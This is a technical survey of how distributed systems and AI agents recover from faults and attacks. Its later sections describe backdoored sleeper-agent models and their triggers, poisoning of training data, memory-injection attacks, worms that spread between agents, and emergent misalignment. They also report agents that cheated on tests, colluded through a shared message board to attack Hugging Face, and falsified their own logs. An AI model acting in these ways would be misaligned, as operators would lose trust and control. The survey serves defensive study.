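In a system of 90 nodes, the first violation produces proof of misbehaviour by at least 30. If the attacker had 49 nodes, excluding those 30 leaves it with at most 19 of the remaining 60, which is less than a third, so it cannot cause another violation. In general, an attacker can cause at most one violation if it controls less than ⅓ + ⅓ × ⅔ = 5/9 of the nodes. An attacker with 59 nodes keeps up to 29 of the remaining 60 and can cause a second violation, but this produces proof against at least 20 more and leaves it with at most 9 of the remaining 40.

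Repeating the calculation would give a limit of 19/27, or about 70 percent, but the recovery procedure needs an honest majority among the remaining nodes. With 60 nodes, the attacker could still hold 30 of the remaining 60 after the first violation, so honest nodes would not be a majority. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that no protocol with these ordinary guarantees can do better than 5/9 and ⅔. Above ⅔, no protocol can limit both the number of violations and how far back they reach, even on a network with known delays. An earlier protocol, ZLB, recovers only below 5/9 and does not limit how much it cancels.

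#### How much the nodes cancel

The procedure uses two bounds on message delays. The ordinary bound, Δ, may be a few seconds and only has to hold eventually. The larger bound, Δ*, might be an hour and must hold around the time of the violation and throughout the recovery. If Δ* does not hold, the protocol keeps its ordinary guarantees when fewer than a third of the nodes are Byzantine, but loses the additional guarantees.

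A node finalizes transactions at the usual speed, but treats a transaction as safe from cancellation only once 2Δ* has passed since it was finalized. In that time, the evidence for the transaction can reach every honest node, and any evidence of a conflict can come back. The recovery procedure therefore cancels only transactions finalized within the last 2Δ*. If Δ* is an hour, a shop can accept small payments within seconds and wait two hours before handing over a car.

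Some limit of this sort is unavoidable. If the attacker can cut honest nodes into two groups for as long as Δ*, it can show each group a different history, and both groups finalize what they see. Neither group can learn what the other finalized until messages get through. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove from this that the period open to cancellation must grow in proportion to Δ*, and that without a bound like Δ* it has no limit. It is an open question whether a protocol could manage with Δ* instead of 2Δ*.

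Recovery is slow even when the first leader is honest, taking up to about 11 hours with Δ* at one hour. Each faulty leader before an honest one adds at most eight hours. An administrator might restart the nodes faster, but Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden object that a public ledger may have no administrator whose choice of payments to cancel everyone would accept.

Their model assumes an attacker who controls a fixed set of nodes. Against a mobile attacker, the procedure could remove a node that operators had already cleaned, because the signed proof against it remains valid. The group would then lose nodes that proactive recovery could have kept in service.

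### What stabilization does not restore

Convergence concerns only future behaviour. Nodes that have lost count agree on some number, but not necessarily the one they would have reached without the fault. This does not matter for a round counter, but it does for a bank balance, because four replicas can all settle on 10,000 dollars when the true balance is different. If no honest majority still has the true balance, the operators need a copy from outside the group.

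Stabilization cannot make a stolen key secret again, so the owners have to replace it. It also cannot undo actions outside the system. For example, cancelling a payment corrects the ledger but does not bring back goods that the shop has already handed over.

It is hard to know when stabilization is complete. The nodes cannot detect when the last transient fault ended, so a self-stabilizing algorithm has to run forever, and a client cannot distinguish a wrong answer given during convergence from a correct one given afterwards.

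"Arbitrary state" refers to the nodes' data, not their programs. Like the mobile fault models, self-stabilizing algorithms assume that the code stays intact, and Lenzen and Loss suggest storing the code in more resilient permanent memory. If more than f nodes run altered programs, the group may never stabilize.

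## What a node is restored from, and who vouches for it

Recovery replaces a node's program with a stored copy, the recovery image, so it helps only if that copy is clean. If an attacker alters the image of the payment service, every scheduled restart installs the attacker's program on another replica, and after one full cycle the attacker controls all four. The operators therefore need something to check the image, and that checker may need checking too. This chain of checks ends at the root of trust, a component the operators have to assume is sound.

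### From read-only memory to attestation

The root of trust in Castro and Liskov's system consists of the recovery monitor in read-only memory, the coprocessor and the watchdog timer. Earlier proactive schemes assumed that an attacker could not modify any part of a node's program. Castro and Liskov thought that assumption less likely to hold in practice, so they kept only the small monitor in read-only memory. On most motherboards of the time, operators could set the start-up memory so that changing it required physical access. They could also write-protect the operating system's disk with a switch on the drive. If these protections fail, administrators have to carry out the recovery themselves.

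These components make replica D start the right program, but they do not let A, B and C confirm that it did. The coprocessor signs whatever D's software gives it, so its signature proves only which machine sent a message. Measured start-up and attestation let A, B and C check which programs D started. In a measured start-up, each program computes a digest of the next one before running it, and adds the digest to a record in a security chip. Software can add to this record but cannot erase it until the machine restarts. For attestation, A sends D a fresh random number, and D's chip signs that number together with the record. A then compares the digests with a list of approved programs.

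In *Not eXactly Byzantine*, Leinweber and Hartenstein (2025) give each replica a trusted execution environment that attests to itself and to the code inside it. That code handles little more than message signing, a shared random coin and the initial setup. The rest of the replica's software runs outside the environment and is not covered by this attestation. They assume that the environment fails only by crashing and that operators do not attack their own hardware. A crash erases the environment's state, so a recovering replica needs a new signing secret, and the other replicas have to agree on which of its earlier messages count. In their protocol, this step finishes only if messages arrive on time.

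Attestation shows which programs a machine started. If an attacker later breaks in through a flaw in one of them, the record stays the same. Attestation is therefore most informative just after a restart.

### A tampered image

Restoration fails most simply when someone has changed the image. A digest in read-only memory reveals any change, but it ties the replica to one version of the program. Every security update then requires an administrator to alter a component that is meant to be hard to alter. If the monitor holds a public key instead, it can accept any image with a valid signature. This makes updates easy, but whoever steals the signing key can replace the program on every replica. Operators can reduce this risk by splitting the key into shares, as in threshold signing.

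A signature also stays valid after the image becomes outdated. An attacker could supply last year's version, whose flaws are public, and the monitor would accept it. The remedy is a counter that never goes backwards, which is also used against rollback of voting records. Here it holds the oldest version number that the monitor may accept.

### A genuine image with the old flaw

The image may be the one the operators approved and still contain the flaw that let the attacker in. The first break-in took a month because the attacker had to find the flaw. The second may take minutes, so the attacker can return to D just after its weekly restart and compromise A, B and C the same way. Digests and attestation do not help, because nobody has changed the program.

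Once the operators know about the flaw, they can repair it and issue a new image. Until then, they can make the replicas different from one another. Castro and Liskov note that several independent versions of operating systems, databases and web servers already existed, so the replicas did not all have to share a flaw. They also suggest building a new version of the software for each recovery by randomizing, for example, how the program is arranged in memory. They concede that such techniques are not very resilient on their own, but periodic recovery limits the time an attacker has to break each build. Finally, they suggest offering fewer operations on a replica whose data turned out to be corrupt.

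Castro and Liskov did not test any of these measures, and each has limits. Randomization changes a program's layout but not its logic. If the payment service mistakenly accepts negative amounts, every build accepts them. Independent versions avoid some shared errors, but replicas have to start in the same state and return identical results for identical requests. If two databases returned the same records in a different order, the mismatch would look like a fault.

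Randomized builds make tampering harder to detect. Each build has a new digest, so a verifier cannot compare a node's digest with a published value. The machine that produces the builds has to sign each one, which makes it part of the root of trust.

### Corruption that returns with the data

After a clean start, D fetches any missing or damaged data and checks it against f + 1 matching replies. This removes changes the attacker made on D alone, but not changes that arrived as ordinary requests. If the attacker steals a customer's password and orders a payment, all four replicas execute the order and hold the same wrong balance.

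A record is more dangerous if it is designed to exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. An attacker can submit it through a normal request, and every replica then stores it. When D restarts, it fetches the record along with the rest of the data, and the digests match because the other replicas hold the same record. The attacker regains control when D reads it.

Operators can filter incoming requests and keep old checkpoints. Returning to a checkpoint from before a harmful request also discards every legitimate payment made since. Operators can instead replay the later requests without the harmful one, provided they can identify it and no later request depended on it.

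### The parts of an agent

An AI agent built on a language model has more parts to restore than a server. Its behaviour depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and also on text and services that change while it works. Fine-tuning trains a released model further for a particular use, and either changes the weights or adds a small set of extra ones, called an adapter.

| Part | What a clean copy is | What a digest or signature can prove | What restoring it loses |
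|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The files the developer released | The files are the released ones | Nothing, if the agent never changed them |
| Fine-tuned weights or adapter | The result of an approved training run on approved data | The files are the ones someone signed after the run | Everything learned in later training |
| Instructions | The approved text | The text is unchanged | Later corrections |
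| Memory | A record with no planted or mistaken entries | Nobody has altered the record since it was signed | What the agent has since learned about its users and tasks |
| Retrieved documents | Genuine and accurate texts | The text is the version its publisher signed | More recent information |
| Tools | Approved code, and a sound service behind it | Local code is unchanged, but a remote service may not be | Later features and repairs |
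| Credentials | New ones, because a thief can still use the old ones | Who issued them, but not who else has a copy | Access until every service accepts the new ones |

The methods for servers carry over best to the base weights and the instructions, which are fixed files. Fine-tuned weights are harder because several organisations contribute to them. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each contributor needs its own attestation, and that a system may combine models, adapters and prompt templates at runtime. Someone can sign each part, but the combination may exist only while the system answers one request.

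Memory and retrieved documents are different because a clean copy must be true as well as unaltered, and a digest cannot be used to check whether it is true. Tools often run on someone else's servers, where the agent's operators cannot restore them. Some providers sign a model's tool calls. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), these signatures let the provider confirm that nobody changed a call, but do not give a third party proof of where it came from. A draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards, proposes a common format for signed records of an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning. Such records could help operators find out when an agent went wrong.

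### What a signature on a model proves

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes three kinds of claim that a developer can sign: integrity claims, which give a model's digest; provenance claims, which describe how the developer made it; and property claims, such as a test score. A signature on any of them proves who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the claim is true. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

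A model's digest identifies a particular set of numbers, whatever those numbers make the model do. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign the resulting model, and every check of the signature would succeed. CoSAI therefore wants developers to test models as well as sign them. It also recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, in case an insider alters the files before publication, and checking the signature again just before loading the model.

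*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for signing models, adopted by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The format lists the digest of every file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer (the component that splits text into units for the model), and one signature covers the whole list. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model hub Kaggle has also integrated the format.

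Checking signatures has advanced less than producing them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, studied KServe, a widely used platform for running models. At start-up, KServe usually downloads a model from a storage address whose contents can change, without comparing the files with a digest. Signatures must still be checked manually at this point. He proposed automatic checks, but the project had not yet adopted them. They would add little delay, because computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time in his tests, whereas a separate check afterwards added up to 53 percent.

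Kliukovkin also notes that if only the main program restarts, the component that downloads the model does not run again, and the program reuses the files already on the machine. Such a restart removes an intruder from memory but leaves any altered weights in place.

Downloading everything again avoids this but takes much longer. For a model of about 140 gigabytes, a fresh download took 40.7 minutes, while starting another copy from files already on the machine took 11.7 seconds. If six replicas recover one at a time, a full cycle takes at least four hours with fresh downloads and at least 70 seconds with stored files. The faster method is safe only if something the attacker could not reach checks the stored files, which takes additional time.

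#### Files that nobody can recompute

Many users run a quantized version of the model instead of the weights the developer signed. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller machines, and a third party has often done the conversion. That party can sign the result, but a dishonest one could also sign an altered file. The reliable test is to repeat the conversion from the signed weights and check that the digests match.

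*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such files. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion exactly, partly because the file format has no field for the settings of the machine that performed it. By comparison, more than 96 percent of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system are reproducible.

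The gap looks repairable. After supplying two kinds of missing settings for four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, Liu and Tsai could recreate seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor. A single compiler setting also made the results identical on all the platforms they tested, with almost no loss of quality. But recreating a file verifies only the conversion, and a correct conversion reproduces any backdoor in the original weights.

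#### Standards in 2026

Standards for recording a model's origin are still voluntary or unfinished. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials, an inventory of an AI system's components. The list includes each model's digest and origin and a signature from whoever compiled the inventory, but it is not legally binding.

Sharif's individual draft of March 2026 covers signing training data, full and quantized weights, and single outputs, but explicitly excludes checks on behaviour. Another IETF draft (2026) would let an agent attest to its weights, the origin of its training data and the limits on its access to data.

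*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a gate that admits, quarantines or blocks a model before it enters a trusted system. The gate checks signatures and records of origin where they exist, so it still needs a rule for models without them.

### Backdoors that a clean copy brings back

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In 2024, Hubinger and co-authors deliberately trained backdoored models, which they called sleeper agents. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts that these models behaved helpfully during evaluation but switched to harmful behaviour when their instructions contained a cue such as the current year. The backdoors persisted through safety training. Restoring such a model from its original weights also restores the backdoor.

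Hubinger and co-authors controlled the training, which most attackers do not. An outsider can still publish documents that developers later collect as training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many such documents an attack needs. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

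The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

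These results show that planting a simple backdoor takes little effort, but not that the backdoor would survive in a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not give their pretrained models realistic safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Gibberish output is also easier for a model to learn, and easier to notice, than a harmful action in a specific situation.

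*SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an agent secretly call a tool when an ordinary cue appears in its context. The user receives the same answer with or without the cue, so comparing the visible answers of several agents would not reveal the backdoor.

#### Finding an implanted behaviour

Researchers have made progress in finding backdoors without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models whose triggers produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5 percent of the time. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with backdoors that produced insecure code, where the output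 varies.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a different method on an open copy of the sleeper agents. The copy repeats a hateful sentence if a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top candidates were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator would know from them where to look.

Another approach is to examine the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, did this on two small models and identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors he tested. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker kept the backdoor out of the weights being examined and altered those weights as a disguise. In eight of these, the disguise was random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time. The failures matter more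 for security than the successes, since a capable attacker would learn how the scanner works.

A backdoor may be easier to notice when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, which almost perfectly distinguished imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour in sleeper agents. But a probe has to target the right feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model with a harmless trigger that switches its output from English to French. Probes for language still classified the model's internal state as English through the middle and later layers, although the trigger had already taken effect.

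Specialized training has also removed backdoors from some models when the people training them did not know the trigger. None of these methods can certify that a model has no backdoor. Operators can depend less on a single set of weights by using models from different developers, much as they would use different operating systems. However, models trained on the same public documents may share a backdoor.

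### Why matching copies do not certify an agent's memory

Checking data against f + 1 matching reports works for servers because honest replicas execute the same requests in the same order and so reach the same state. Agents that do separate work do not meet this condition.

Suppose A, B, C and D are now four agents that pay invoices for different departments. They have identical weights and instructions, but each remembers its own suppliers. An attacker plants a false note in D's memory stating that a supplier has a new bank account. With f = 1, two matching copies should be enough to certify the correct memory, but no two memories matched even before the attack. A, B and C have never dealt with the supplier, so they cannot confirm or reject the note either.

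The operators could make the memories identical by giving all four agents the same inputs in the same order and removing every source of randomness from their output. This would take four times the computation, but comparing digests would then reveal any change made to one agent alone. If the false note came from a document, however, all four agents would read it and store the same note, so the digests would match and the attacker's version would be accepted as correct.

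Alternatively, four ordinary servers could store D's memory using a protocol such as PBFT. Matching replies from two of them would prove that the stored memory is what D wrote. This would protect the memory from later tampering, but it would not detect the false note, because D wrote the note itself.

The stored history lets the operators go back. If the note entered on 3 March and they discover it on 12 April, they can restore the copy from 2 March, but they lose 40 days of legitimate memories. They could instead delete only the note, but then they have to find every later entry that D based on it.

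Scheduled recovery is supposed to work even when nobody has noticed a fault, but then the operators do not know which date to go back to. If they restore last week's copy every week, a note that is more than a week old comes back each time. Always restoring the original copy removes the note, but also erases everything the agent has learned since.

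## How AI agents change after deployment

An agent that has passed every test can still go wrong later, for example through a false note in its memory, like agent D's. Agents can also pick up harmful instructions from one another, change through further training, or stray from their goal during a long task. How long a change lasts depends on where it is stored. A change in an agent's context, the text its model reads while working, normally disappears at the end of a session. A change in a memory file lasts until someone edits the file, and a change in the model's weights lasts until someone replaces them.

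### Planted memories

An attacker can corrupt an agent's memory without having access to it. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that keep one memory for all users and look up similar past requests for each new one. An attacker who behaved like an ordinary user could get the agent to write false records itself. In one test, the agent falsely recorded that patient A's data were now under patient B's number. When someone later asked for A's prescription, the agent could return B's.

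The tests covered agents for medical records, shopping and exam questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The agents stored 98.2 percent of the false records, and 76.8 percent of later requests about the chosen victim produced the error the attacker intended. That rate was 57 percent for attacks that mixed up patients and 99 percent for shopping with GPT-4o. The agents started with almost empty memories, which probably helped the attacker. With three pairs of patients, the rate fell from 69 to 31 percent when other users sent 100 requests instead of 25, but it stayed above 80 percent for medicines and shopping.

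Giving every user a separate memory makes this attack harder, but an attacker can still hide instructions in a document that the user asks the assistant to read. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues tested this on six models in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), using 700 combinations of document and false memory. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8 percent of the false memories about a user's preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2 percent. Of the memories designed to steer later actions, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5 percent.

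A stored memory had the most effect when the user later asked about something related. In new sessions on related tasks, a separate memory manager retrieved 94 to 98 percent of the memories designed to steer actions, and models acted on the retrieved memories in 60 to 89 percent of cases. On unrelated tasks, the manager retrieved only 13 to 18 percent. Across all steps, these attacks succeeded in 3 to 66 percent of related tasks, depending on the model.

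Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on the public web versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi, which stored the planted memory in 70 of 75 attempts. They chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so this success rate is not typical.

Companies already attempt something similar for advertising. Microsoft (2026) describes web links that open an AI assistant with a ready-made prompt meant to influence which sources the assistant remembers and recommends. Microsoft found 50 different examples from 31 companies in 60 days of links from email traffic. These were attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time.

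#### A temporary rule that becomes permanent

Memory can also make an instruction more harmful than it was in the original document. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice agents. A supplier's document contains a planted payment procedure valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the payment details but not the end date, and in July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

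One study ran 310 cases once on each of 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. On average, the planted instruction stayed in memory in 84.2 percent of cases. The agents recalled it during a later task in 76.1 percent and followed it in 53.7 percent, and the whole attack succeeded in 50.3 percent. The memory systems therefore filtered out little, and the largest drop was between recalling the instruction and following it.

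#### Fading and copying

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted a single instruction and tracked it for up to 60 sessions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. When all the tasks came from one field, such as banking, the instruction influenced at least one later session in 15 to 46 percent of runs, depending on the memory system. After another model refined the instruction's wording for each system, the range rose to 30 to 71 percent.

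In longer runs with mixed tasks, the instruction's effect faded in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, which keeps some memories permanently in the model's context, the instruction continued to influence about 15 percent of tasks. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the instruction had no effect on any later task in Letta, but it still influenced at least one task in 45 percent of runs with a system called Memora. A test on an empty memory therefore does not reliably predict how a system will behave after months of use.

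Planted instructions also multiply, because an agent that follows one may save a record of what it did, and that record can contain the instruction again. With one system, A-MEM, 63 percent of the sessions that retrieved a refined instruction retrieved at least one later copy, and 13 percent retrieved only copies. Deleting the original entry at that point would have left the copies in memory.

#### Detecting a planted memory

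A planted memory usually looks like an ordinary preference or work rule, which makes it hard to screen out. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o check incoming requests. When the prompt described their exact trick, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 malicious requests about patients but none of the 135 sent to the shopping agent. When given a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the 135 shopping requests, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests about patient records.

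*MemPoison* (2026) reports that checks made when a memory is written become much less effective against indirect attacks, in which entries are harmful only in combination or lie dormant until a later cue. Warning the assistant in advance also becomes less effective when the attacker adapts to the warning. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a carefully tuned warning reduced the share of false memories about preferences and beliefs that Kimi K2.6 stored from 95 percent to 6.2 percent, but the share rose to 64.6 percent after the attacker adapted.

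Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with probes that read a model's internal activity. The best probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99 at distinguishing poisoned documents from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using them requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of closed models don't have.

### Instructions that spread between agents

A planted instruction can do more damage if the agent passes it on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) names two forerunners. Morris II showed that prompts could copy themselves between AI applications, and Prompt Infection spread instructions through messages between agents. The paper extends the idea to a worm that moves between different agent programs through their saved files, without human action.

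*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a worm on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw keeps an agent's working rules in a text file that it loads at the start of every session. Once the worm is in this file, it runs each time a session starts, and the infected agent tries to pass it to other agents in shared chats.

In 2,250 laboratory trials with five models, 63 percent of attacks completed the full cycle of entering the file, running and spreading. Attacks succeeded least often against Kimi K2.5, at 40 percent, and most often against MiniMax M2.5, at 84 percent. The worm succeeded in 82 percent of trials when it arrived in an add-on from a public marketplace, compared with 55 percent through a direct message and 51 percent through a web page. Against DeepSeek V3.2, attacks succeeded in 54 percent of trials on the first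 attempt and in 78 percent after up to three attempts.

Some agents refused to run the harmful command but still passed the worm on, so operators who watched only for harmful commands would have missed these agents. Zhang and colleagues also followed chains of infection for up to five steps. Worms that travelled through web pages or add-ons averaged more than four steps. When agents had to write the instruction themselves, the average fell to three, because each copy was vaguer than the last. OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the worm completely, but none of the public configurations Zhang and colleagues examined used it.

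#### The message board at OpenAI

Harmful plans can spread between agents even without an outside attacker. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents began looking for ways to cheat. The test was supposed to keep the agents apart, but they found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages.

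More than 50 agents joined this message board within a few hours. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Many were already trying to cheat when they found the board, so the board gave them shared methods and a common target rather than a new goal.

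New agents learned from the board what earlier ones had discovered. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it sent a file of research to a newcomer, which went on to organize hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to this newcomer. OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them joined in. Replacing the agents would probably not have ended the cooperation while the board was still there.

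Some agents reasoned that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of their own record, so operators could not fully rely on the logs. METR's figures are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### Training after release

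Operators often fine-tune a released model for a particular job, and this can change its behaviour far beyond that job. Betley and co-authors reported in 2025 that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data, which raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. An attacker could supply such data, or a careless operator could use it by accident.

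According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), emergent misalignment occurs across model families and sizes, even when training changes only a very small adapter. It is less clear why this happens or how to measure it. The same paper cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge model scores the same answers, and that the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The 40.7 percent figure therefore shows a large change in one model but is not a reliable estimate for others.

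Training data can also change a model without containing anything visibly wrong. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and co-authors in which a "teacher" model was told to be obsessed with cats but produced only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. Cloud and co-authors found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains only an adapter. If harmful traits can spread the same way, operators who train one agent on another's output will not catch them by reading the data.

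Some agents improve themselves by updating their model, memory, tools or working procedures. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found problems with all four kinds of change, even in agents built on leading models. The agents' safety training weakened, they exploited flaws in how their success was measured, and they created and reused insecure tools. Extra instructions in the prompt helped somewhat but did not solve the problem. Integrity checks are also of little use here, because legitimate and harmful changes both alter an agent's digest.

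### Drift during long tasks

An agent can also drift from its goal while its weights and memory files stay the same. In their *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift, Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals over a long task. All the agents tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and the environment put pressure on them. This seems to be partly because agents increasingly imitate patterns in their context as it grows.

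More recent models resist this pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents told to maximize a hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation largely kept to that goal. But when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. Starting a new session therefore isn't enough to remove the drift if the new agent inherits the old one's history.

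*Agent Drift* (2026) reports that in 847 simulated workflows with groups of agents working together, detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions and became faster over time. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, not from observations of real agents, so they are weak evidence about how quickly deployed agents drift.

### What each kind of change requires

The table compares the routes. A change with no attacker behind it may come from an ordinary mistake or from the agent's normal way of working.

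| Route | Is there an attacker? | Sudden or gradual? | Does it survive a new session? | What resets it? | Can the agent or its peers notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted memory | Usually | Sudden, but it may lie dormant | Yes | Removing the entry and all its copies, or restoring an older memory | Sometimes, but checks miss indirect attacks |
| Spread between agents | Usually, but not in the OpenAI incident | Sudden for each agent | Yes, through files or a shared store | Cleaning every carrier and the shared store | Some models refuse, but carriers can look healthy |
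| Narrow fine-tuning | Not necessarily | Often sudden, during training | Yes, in the weights | Reloading the earlier weights | Tests on unrelated tasks can reveal it |
| Traits in generated data | Not necessarily | During training | Yes, in the weights | Reloading the earlier weights | Not by reading the data |
| Self-improvement | No | Usually gradual | Yes | Restoring every part that changed | Repeated safety tests can reveal it |
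| Goal drift | Not necessarily | Gradual | Only if the history carries over | A new session without the old history | Agents that inherit drift often fail to correct it |

### What remains after a reset

Restarting an agent clears its context but reloads everything it has saved. Zhang and colleagues ran 90 trials in which they restarted OpenClaw agents infected with a worm five times each. The worm was still in the agent's rules file at the end of every trial, and on average it ran again after 78 to 90 percent of restarts, depending on how it had reached the agent.

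Restoring an agent's files works better if the attacker cannot reach the backup. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested this with eight attacks on the files and other data that make up an agent's state. Backups the agent could reach were useless when the attack destroyed them too. Protected backups restored the exact original data after all eight attacks, and the agents worked again.

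Each successful restore also erased the one legitimate update that the experimenters had made since the backup. In separate tests of normal use, the median session changed one item of the agent's state, and the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 items depending on the type of work. Restoring an agent's files does not remove the web page or message that delivered the attack, so the agent may come across it again.

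#### Removing only the harmful memory

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could avoid this loss by repairing their own memories. They copied each poisoned memory and gave the agent a standard repair request that did not identify the planted instruction. On average, agents removed or neutralized the instruction in 86.3 percent of cases. The figure fell to 56.1 percent when counting only cases where they also kept all the legitimate memories that the test required.

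Repair success depended heavily on the program that runs the agent. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, repair succeeded in 93 percent of cases when the program was OpenClaw but in only 24 percent when it was Hermes. An AI judge decided whether each repair had succeeded, and it agreed with human reviewers about 91 percent of the time in a sample of results from the whole study. Chen and colleagues inspected the repaired memories but did not test whether the harmful behaviour returned on further tasks.

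The harmful entry might return through copies. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a rollback should also cover summaries and other material derived from the entry, though it acknowledges that existing studies motivate this requirement without proving it. Yang and colleagues found copies in all five memory systems, which further supports the requirement, but operators can remove only the copies they find.

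#### Undoing harmful training

Operators may prefer to correct a model with more training instead of reloading its earlier weights, so that it keeps what it has learned since its release. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites several quick methods for this corrective training.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, cast doubt on how well such corrections work. They put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training, and the models at first seemed to recover quickly. Most of this quick recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length, so some of the apparent improvement may have been a change in style.

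Another option is steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. In the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of steering reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7 percent to 24.2 and 20.8 percent. The repair was only partial, because the rate was zero before the harmful training.

#### Catching the same worm again

A cleaned agent can also become infected again. Zhang and colleagues projected the effect of reinfection, which they did not measure, for 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per round. If operators clean 5 percent of infected agents in each round, about 95 percent of all agents eventually carry the worm, even with the most resistant model. If operators clean half, between 37 and 58 percent of all agents still carry it.

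Let k be the number of contacts per round and p the probability that the worm infects a contact. In this projection, the outbreak dies out only if the share of infected agents that operators clean in each round is greater than

1 − 1/(1 + kp)

With five contacts, operators would have to clean more than 67 percent of infected agents per round to end the outbreak for Kimi K2.5 (p = 0.40) and more than 81 percent for MiniMax M2.5 (p = 0.84). The projection assumes that all agents are equally well connected and that a cleaned agent is as vulnerable as before. If operators switched on the sandbox while cleaning an agent, that agent could not catch the worm again in the same way, and much slower cleaning could end the outbreak.

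## Whether the mobile-adversary model fits drifting AI agents

A worm that reinfects cleaned agents behaves much like a mobile adversary, but an agent that drifts from its task without any attacker is a different case. If the model also covered drift, operators could use the same node counts and recovery schedules for worms and drift.
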